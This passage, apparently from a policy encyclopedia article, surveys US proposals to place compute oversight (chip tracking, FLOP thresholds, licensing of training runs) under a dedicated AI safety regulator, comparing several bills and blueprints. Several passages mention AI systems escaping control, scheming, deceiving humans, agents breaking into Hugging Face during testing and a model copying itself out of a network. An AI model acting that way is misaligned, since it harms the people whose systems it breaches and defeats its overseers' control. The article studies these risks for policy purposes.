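# Proposals to give compute oversight to a dedicated AI safety regulator

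## What compute oversight is and who holds it in the United States

Compute oversight is the supervision of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Compute means processing power, which in practice comes from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. A training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data, requires a great deal of it. Frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, require the most. A government that can track these chips, or decide who gets them, has some control over who trains which models.

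In the United States, authority over compute belongs mainly to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls. Its purpose is to keep sensitive American technology from foreign adversaries, and it is not responsible for judging whether a model that an American company trains at home is safe. Some proposals would therefore give some or all of this authority to a dedicated AI safety regulator, whose main statutory task would be to reduce risks from AI systems. The regulator could be a new agency, a commission or an office inside an existing department.

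### Why governments look to chips

Chips are physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and finished models, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base the case for governing chips on four properties. A large training run is hard to hide because it uses thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and a buyer who is refused cannot download them instead. Officials can count chips and use their number and type to work out how much a site could compute. Finally, very few firms design the chips, fabricate them or build the machines that print their circuits.

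Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have fewer manufacturers than the nuclear trade, where governments have controlled exports for decades. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

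Compute oversight assumes that the most capable models will continue to need the most compute, as Belfield states explicitly. If better algorithms let a small cluster do the work of a large one, or if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites, controlling chips will be a much less effective way to oversee AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware controls are workable because chipmaking is concentrated, and that this concentration may last only about as long as engineers would need to build the more ambitious controls.

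### FLOP and compute thresholds

The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times more. (The speed of a chip is a different quantity, operations per second, and the two are easy to mix up.)

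A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and the model's developer must assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports to the government above 10^26 FLOP.

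To see what 10^26 means physically, take a site with 120,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so suppose that the run achieves 40% of that speed. The time to reach the threshold is then

$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{120{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = \frac{10^{26}}{4.8 \times 10^{19}} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

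or about 24 days. The same site would pass the European threshold in under two and a half days.

Executive Order 14110 also required reporting based on a site's computing capacity, regardless of what ran on it. According to Ansari, the requirement covered clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations a second and networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. The 120,000 chips in the example can perform a combined 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second at full speed, so with fast enough networking the site would have been covered before it trained anything. Unless developers have to declare their plans, a regulator that wants advance warning needs a capacity test like this one, because a running total of FLOP reaches the threshold only once most of the work is done.

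The concern is what a model can do, but Belfield explains that developers often discover this only after training the model, and sometimes only after releasing it. They know the compute budget in advance, so the number of operations serves as a rough proxy for risk.

One weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that it becomes outdated in two ways. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer at 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 in about twenty months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Algorithmic progress also lets developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, so a model capable enough to warrant scrutiny can fall below a threshold it would have exceeded with last year's methods.

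Developers can also deliberately stay under a threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), adding capabilities to an existing model with a little extra training (fine-tuning), or splitting a run between sites that report separately. Ansari found that neither the European nor the American scheme had an independent technical means of verifying the compute figures that companies reported. Some dangerous systems also need too little compute to come near a threshold. Sastry and colleagues single out narrow models, for instance in military applications.

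Despite these criticisms, few people in the field have given up on thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called them "often imperfect but necessary" and asked for a mechanism to revise the metric as well as the number. That seems right, and it means that the institution in charge of thresholds has to understand the technology well enough to know when to revise them.

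### Four powers

"Oversight" covers several things a government might do, and an agency can have the power to do one without the others. Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute into visibility, allocation and enforcement. To decide which agency should do what, it is more useful to distinguish four legal powers: to know, to permit, to check and to stop.

The power to know lets an agency demand information. The agency can require developers to report large training runs, cloud companies to identify their big customers, or owners to enter their hardware in a chip registry. The registry records who holds which AI chips, where and in what quantity. Much of the underlying data already exists because cloud providers log chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now, though it misses chips that a company runs on its own premises.

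Licensing is the power to permit: anyone planning a covered activity must first ask the agency, which may refuse or attach conditions. A licence can cover the sale of a chip, the operation of a cluster, a training run or the release of a model, which are very different regimes. Belfield imagines requiring notice of planned frontier runs at first, then a risk assessment before each run. Eventually, runs might also need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do.

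The power to check lets a regulator rely on what companies report. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare its chips with the registry. Location verification would let an official confirm remotely that a chip is where its owner claims. Belfield also describes a scheme in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor doesn't learn what it is computing. Of the four powers, this one depends most on technology that does not exist yet. Classifiers can distinguish AI training from other workloads with 95% accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise what they are doing. Meters built into the chip to count operations have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to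 develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to carry them.

The power to stop lets an agency order a halt to a shipment or a run and punish anyone who goes ahead anyway. This power is of little use without the other three, because an agency cannot halt a run it doesn't know about.

### Who holds the powers today

At the end of 2026, federal authority to exercise these four powers differs between chip exports and domestic training.

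| Power | Chip exports and chips abroad | Training runs in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| To know | Licence applications, customer records, monthly reports on some shipments | No standing federal reporting duty since January 2025 |
| To permit | BIS licences, with review by Defense, State and Energy | None; pre-release review of models is voluntary |
| To check | BIS investigators, few of them abroad; exporters' own checks on customers | CAISI tests models if the developer agrees |
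| To stop | Licence refusals, letters to single companies, fines, prosecutions | No power designed for the purpose |

BIS writes the chip rules and enforces them. A company that wants to send a controlled chip to a restricted destination applies to BIS for a licence, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy review the application. BIS can also require a licence without publishing a rule, by sending a company an is-informed letter that applies only to that company and to specified transactions. Violators face fines and sometimes prison. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the head of BIS told Congress that the bureau's penalties for 2025 totalled $324 million, and described an indictment of three people over a scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

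A November 2026 rule extended export controls from chips to how their owners use them. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in place abroad can fall under the rule later if the operator takes on such a customer. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exemption requires monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules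 For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

All four powers therefore exist for exports, but the power to check is weak. In July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas, by Kessler's count. The new rule leaves much of the work to exporters, who must keep records of how a data centre vets its customers. Katten notes that if the data centre refuses to provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

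The agency that formally holds a power is not always the one that exercises it. The press release for the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the wording as a sign that departments had disagreed about issuing the rule at all. Proposals to move compute oversight out of BIS should take into account that BIS did not write this rule.

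The United States now has almost no domestic compute oversight. Under Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department required developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, security and safety tests for a little over a year, until the order was revoked in January 2025. The requirement rested mainly on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. BIS had mostly used this Korean War statute's information-gathering power for one-off surveys of defence industries. Ansari treats the episode as proof that compute reporting is administratively workable, but the evidence for that is thin. When the Institute examined the scheme, Commerce had published no details of what companies had to file.

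The remaining oversight is voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, let alone to disclose or halt a training run. The House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, though most writers on the subject still call it CAISI.

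President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 kept to the voluntary approach. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights a clause stating that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models. However, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April, when the developer Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking abilities, together amount to a licensing regime in practice, although no single step does. If that is correct, the government already has some power to delay a release, but no statute defines when it may use that power. It would cover finished models, but not the training runs or chips used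 to produce them.

The November rule's trigger, 12 million units on BIS's scale of chip performance, equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed and use assumed in the example above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. An overseas data centre needs the US government's permission to rent that much capacity, or slightly more, to a Chinese company. By contrast, an American developer can fill a site with 120,000 chips and pass 10^26 FLOP in under a month without having to notify any federal agency.

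People disagree about whether that gap needs filling, and a full regime would almost certainly take an act of Congress. The Institute for Law & AI searched a long list of existing statutes for one that would let the government track and license frontier AI, and its short answer was "no". Congress could give the missing domestic powers to BIS, which already knows the chips and the companies, or to a new regulator dedicated to AI safety. If it chose a new regulator, it would also have to decide whether to move export licensing there or leave it with BIS.

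## Proposals for an agency that licenses training runs and computing clusters

The idea of licensing large AI models reached Congress in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. When senators asked where to draw the line, Altman said an amount of compute would be the easiest threshold to use. He preferred thresholds based on what a model can do, but thought they were harder to define.

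Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published a blueprint called *Governing AI* in the same month. It proposed one licence for the most capable models and another for the data centres that train and run them. To get the second, an operator would have to meet digital and physical security standards and perhaps show that it complied with export controls. A developer without access to a licensed site would have nowhere to run its model. Critics pointed out that OpenAI and Microsoft were among the few companies sure to qualify.

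In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a short framework under which an independent oversight body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. The framework set no compute threshold. It mentioned chips only in a separate passage on export controls against China and Russia, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have kept its role.

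None of these calls produced a licensing law. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make developers get government approval before releasing a model. By September 2026 he had agreed with a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Hawley and Blumenthal turned in 2025 to a bill centered on mandatory testing.

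### The 2024 Senate framework and its bill

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a more specific version of the idea. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, covers only models that are trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and are either general-purpose or meant for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work.

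The first duties would fall on companies that sell or rent out computing hardware. They would have to report large purchases and large amounts of use to the oversight body and know who their customers are, especially foreign ones. The senators suggested borrowing the hardware threshold from Executive Order 14110. If that means the order's figure for clusters, 10^20 operations a second, the threshold equals 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example, so the supplier of the 120,000-chip site would have to report the sale.

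The developer would notify the oversight body before starting a training run, but would not need its permission. The developer would also have to build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. It would need a licence before release, and the evaluation could consider only whether the safeguards are good enough against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A model judged low-risk might be licensed for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. This narrow remit would spare developers a general inquiry into the effects of their products, but it would also leave out the danger that a system escapes human control, which is the main concern behind the later proposals. The framework includes no penalties.

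The senators did not insist on a new agency. They listed four possible homes for these powers:

- a committee of several agencies, modelled on the one that reviews foreign investments in American companies
- the Commerce Department, using NIST and BIS
- the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and knows both supercomputing and nuclear secrets
- a new agency

In the second case, BIS would have kept its export work and gained a share of the domestic powers. The senators wanted whichever body received the powers to employ AI engineers and borrow weapons and security specialists from other agencies.

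Romney and several colleagues turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, in December 2024. They chose Commerce. A new AI Safety Review Office would have reviewed frontier models before deployment, under an official whom the Senate had to confirm, and the reporting duties for chips and data centres carried over from the framework. The bill lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney left the Senate. (The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would also put a new under secretary in Commerce, but it regulates developers by revenue and resources.)

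The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, also published a model bill in April 2024 that went further than the senators had. The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern, and required permits for the upper tiers. Owners of high-performance chips would have had to register them, and the government would have gained emergency powers to halt dangerous AI work. No member of Congress introduced the bill, and the group ran out of money in 2025.

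### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants developers to need permission before they start training. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would take the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, out of the Commerce Department and turn it into an independent commission that issues three kinds of licence. Data centres and cloud providers with a capacity above 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence, developers would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and anyone who builds an application on a licensed model would need an application licence.

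The owner of the 120,000-chip site would buy its chips much as it would today, because the scheme puts no condition on the sale and BIS has authority only if the chips leave the country. The site would need a compute licence once it passed 10^17 operations a second, which takes about 100 chips. To hold the licence, the operator would have to keep track of its hardware and verify its customers' identities, as a bank does.

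A developer who wants to train a model there then applies for a training licence. The application must explain how the developer will manage the risks of building and deploying the model, and how it would shut the system down if the risk became unacceptable. Without the licence, the developer may use the site only for existing models and smaller runs. A single run using the whole site would pass the threshold after about two days. If the commission grants the licence, the finished model still needs application licences, which are automatic when a new application closely resembles an approved one and adds no significant capability.

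ControlAI sets no deadline for a decision on the training licence. The site could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a month of waiting. The developer would not lose all of that computation, since it can use the time for other work, but a statute would need a time limit or some other way to deal with delays.

The threshold for the compute licence is also very low. A hundred chips, running at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, would need almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations. The licence would therefore cover many clusters that could never train a frontier model on their own, and the commission would have to process all the applications. Executive Order 14110 set its cluster threshold a thousand times higher. The low figure could be defended on the grounds that developers may learn to spread a run over many small sites, but ControlAI does not make that argument.

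Some rules apply to models of any size. The commission would ban systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, break out of their assigned environment, or improve other AI systems. A separate board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* written for governments in general adds that developers who break these bans could lose their licences, have their systems deleted and face prosecution. Neither version mentions export controls, so BIS would presumably keep them.

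### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most recent plan on 3 September 2026. In a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they promised to pause advanced AI until "a new, federal AI regulatory body" had written rules, but they did not name that body or give it a compute threshold. The bill they introduced on 23 September would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. It defines advanced AI as any system trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

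Work on such systems would stop immediately until the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before developing a model and get approval before deploying it, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. Superintelligence would remain illegal, as would systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction.

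The department's power over compute would come mainly from its power over developers. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that AI companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The secretary could also adjust the threshold as the technology advanced. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. The sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, does not give the department any control over who may buy chips. It lists export controls among the policies for preventing superintelligence abroad but does not propose moving them from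 BIS.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is low for 2026. By Belfield's estimate, GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took twice that much. The number of chips that would reach the threshold in 90 days, at the speed and efficiency assumed earlier, is

$$N = \frac{10^{25}}{7.8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{s} \times 4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{operations/s}} \approx 3{,}200.$$

At 10^26 FLOP the figure is about 32,000. So until the department issued its rules, the pause would stop companies from training models that are now far behind the frontier. The secretary could fix that by adjusting the threshold, but the law would have its harshest effect before there was a department to do so.

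The table compares the three designs by the four powers.

| | 2024 Senate framework | ControlAI | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Above 10^26 FLOP, if general-purpose or meant for one of four high-risk fields | 10^25 FLOP for a model; 10^17 operations a second for a data centre | 10^25 FLOP, adjustable by the secretary |
| To know | Sellers and cloud companies report large sales and use; developers give notice before training | Developers file risk plans with their applications | Developers submit plans before development |
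| To permit | Licence to release a model, none to train it | Licences to run a data centre, train a model and build applications | Charter for the company, approval of each model before deployment |
| To check | Evaluation before release, limited to four risks | Licensed sites track hardware and vet customers | Access to developers' systems and data centres |
| To stop | Refusal of a release licence | Refusal or loss of a licence; shutdown orders | Immediate pause; orders to disconnect, modify or disable systems |
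| Penalties | None stated | Loss of licence, deletion of systems, prosecution | Up to 20 years in prison, ten-year bans from the industry, loss of charter, forfeiture of assets |
| Left to BIS | Export controls, and perhaps part of the new scheme | Export controls | Export controls |

Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group also worried about superintelligence, asked for "a more measured approach". Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. The bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee afterwards, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.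 They will lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and President Trump could veto whatever passes.

Sanders had already proposed a more direct control on compute. In March 2026 he introduced a bill to pause the building of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would have limited the growth of computing power without requiring an agency to judge any model.

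### The argument for licensing by compute

The case for these schemes has three premises: that the largest training runs produce the most dangerous models, that regulators can detect those runs early from their compute use, and that a body devoted to safety is the best judge of whether a run should go ahead.

The biggest AI advances of the past decade came with enormous increases in training compute, which supports the first premise. In 2024, Belfield expected that this growth could continue, with a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030. Such a run would need tens of millions of chips and about as much electricity as the largest nuclear plants produce. If the danger lies in the largest training runs, a regulator can monitor five or ten companies and leave everyone else alone.

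However, models can become more capable without a larger training run. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that a model gets better at hard problems when it computes for longer before answering. That computation happens after training, each time someone uses the model, so a training threshold doesn't count it. Better tools and instructions, or many copies of a model working together, can also add abilities. A regulator might license a model based on what it could do in its first month and find a year later that users had made it much more capable without training it further.

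A model can also cause harm before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to WLRN, the incident helped prompt the bills of that summer and autumn. The evaluation group METR reported that the agents were being tested for hacking ability at the time. The release licence in the Senate framework would not govern how a company tests its own models, but a training licence might if the regulator attached testing conditions to it.

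ControlAI and the Sanders-Casar bill partly address this objection with rules on what models can do. ControlAI would review modifications that make a licensed model more capable, and both would ban certain abilities. But to enforce such rules, the regulator has to test models, and counting chips will not help much with that. The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Training compute is a reasonable way to choose which developers to examine first, but a licence based on it alone would miss a growing share of the risk.

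The second premise, that compute gives early warning, is strongest when a company is building a new site. The purchase of 120,000 chips is hard to hide and happens months before the first run. Belfield adds that in 2024 only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each, and that every run took months and a large part of the company's computing power. Reviewing them all would be manageable.

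Once the site is open, though, a regulator can learn little from the hardware about how it is being used. The same chips can serve customers one day and start a covered training run the next, with no change in the chip registry. The developer has to give notice of the run, and the technical methods for detecting an unreported one are still immature. A regulator would depend on penalties, access to company records and the difficulty of keeping a run of that size secret from hundreds of employees. These would probably deter a large American company with much to lose. They would be less reliable at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, where a firm with a few thousand chips could carry out a covered run.

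Belfield suggests a stronger incentive, which is to bar companies that refuse oversight from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. This would be the most direct use of power over compute, because an unwilling developer would be stopped before it had the means to train anything. ControlAI's compute licence comes closest, since the commission could refuse it to a data centre. Neither the Senate framework nor the Sanders-Casar bill, as its sponsors describe it, makes buying chips domestically conditional on good conduct.

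The third premise concerns who should decide. BIS's export work doesn't give it the expertise to judge whether a model might deceive its operators. However, no agency can know this before training starts, and often the developer can't either. Belfield proposes that developers submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators file for nuclear power plants. But engineers can predict how a reactor of a known design will behave much better than developers can predict how a new model will.

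In licensing a training run, the agency would therefore mostly be judging the developer's precautions. It could ask how well the developer protects the model against theft, when it will pause to run tests, and which results would make it stop. These precautions are worth checking. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs. But specialists in security and testing could also assess such precautions from inside Commerce or Energy, so the third premise is a good argument for hiring people who understand AI risks but a weaker one for a separate agency. ControlAI concedes in a footnote that there are "a wide range of costs and benefits" to leaving Commerce. It accepts other homes for the regulator, except Defense and the intelligence agencies,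 where legal limits on dealings with Americans would hinder the regulator's work.

Opponents also ask what a refusal would achieve if the training moved abroad. Roll Call reports that some people in the tech industry objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Export controls partly address this problem, because BIS can withhold the chips a foreign developer needs. They are less useful against an American developer refused a licence at home, since the November 2026 rule exempts American companies' own sites in countries such as Malaysia. The developer could do the same run there unless the new law applied to American companies wherever they train, or BIS agreed to treat the regulator's refusal as a reason to block the chip shipment.

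## Proposals that regulate AI developers rather than chips

Most of the AI safety bills and blueprints that circulated in Washington in 2025 and 2026 would supervise the companies that build AI models but not their hardware. They still use a compute threshold to decide which companies to cover, and most set it at 10^26 FLOP. The rules for covered companies concern safety plans, tests, incident reports and emergency orders. Under most of these proposals, a company could install 120,000 chips at one site and start a training run without reporting the purchase or announcing the run.

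### Offices inside existing departments

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have 90 days to start its evaluations, some of them classified. The evaluations would estimate how likely a model is to escape control, scheme, threaten critical infrastructure or become a weapon for a foreign adversary. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. They could not deploy a model without complying, and violators would face daily fines.

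Developers appear to have to take part in the programme, rather than pass a test, before they can deploy a model. The department would also draw up a plan for permanent oversight, which would presumably determine what happens to a model with bad results. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new compute threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. The materials developers must supply describe the model, not the chips or the site.

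Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, chose the Commerce Department instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July, applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The duties grow with a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

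- Every frontier developer publishes a report when it deploys a new model and tells the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending also registers, publishes a safety framework and hires an outside auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending also hires an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a government licence, which reports on its safety at least every six months.

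A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the IVOs. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods for judging whether a developer controls catastrophic risk well enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which has long promoted this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored it.

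Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model, and only after finding an imminent risk that it would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The order could suspend development and internal use as well as release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. The secretary would consult the under secretary but could overrule them.

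The summary adds that no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. This would affect BIS even though the bill does not change export controls. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The government lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. Under the FRONTIER Act, BIS could still refuse to license chips for foreign buyers, but it probably could not use export controls again to take a model out of service because of catastrophic risk.

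The bill gives little support to the office that would carry it out. The LessWrong forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the office. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary, without the Senate confirmation that Romney's 2024 bill required. Registration fees would pay for the registry, and the official summary lists no other funding.

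The under secretary could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep the law focused on the frontier as training runs grow, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not be covered until Congress amended the law.

Fathom supported the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan's revision of November 2026 would allow this through an Office of AI Security that could order corrections. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. It would override state AI laws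 only where they are less strict.

The original bill's registration form collects a company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither the form nor the reported changes would give the government information about hardware.

### A public regulator with binding standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government rather than private verifiers to decide what counts as safe. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, covers developers that have trained or started training a model of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would set minimum standards for five kinds of risk:

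- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- hacking
- the automation of AI research
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

It would revise them on a fixed cycle, and no revision could reduce the margin of safety.

Government examiners would do the testing at first. A standing team would also inspect each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could help once an official had certified that enough competent ones existed, but the government would always do some examinations itself. In the final phase, a developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would choose a second. The developer's fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, so developers would not pay verifiers directly.

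In an emergency, a senior official could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI does not insist on a new agency and would accept the Commerce Department, or several bodies sharing the work.

Besides the threshold, the blueprint's only provision on compute is a reporting requirement. Developers would report every quarter how far they had automated their own research, including the share of compute that AI systems use for it without human direction. The share alone would not show how much compute that is, because a developer that reports 30% might have 10,000 chips or 120,000.

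Anthropic published its own framework, modeled on aviation safety, in June 2026 and later shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill covers developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with Commerce. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that the companies might pay those evaluators themselves.

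The government could stop a model only if Commerce persuaded a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. All other agencies would lose any power to suspend a model. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading labs had disclosed came near that scale. But the test is based on near-term risk, so a judge could order a model stopped before anyone was hurt.

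Anthropic's draft differs from ARI's plan and the FRONTIER Act mainly in requiring an official to go to a judge before a developer can be ordered to shut down a model. If an evaluator found on a Friday night that a model was copying itself out of a developer's network, an official under the other two schemes could order a shutdown and defend the order in court later. Going to a judge first protects companies against arbitrary orders, which is a reasonable worry after the Fable 5 episode, but it would delay the response to an emergency in which hours matter.

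OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint combines evaluations of severe risks with outside audits and conditions on federal purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on methods that do not exist yet. A regulator can enforce a safety standard only if it can measure whether a model complies, so every proposal in this section has the same problem. ARI would at least have the regulator revise its standards as the science improves.

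Another bill with binding public standards may follow. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a bipartisan outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026.

### Self-regulation under a government supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members, who are American stockbrokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that membership is compulsory, the industry funds it, and a government agency supervises it, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress has used the same arrangement for the reliability of the electricity grid and for horse racing.

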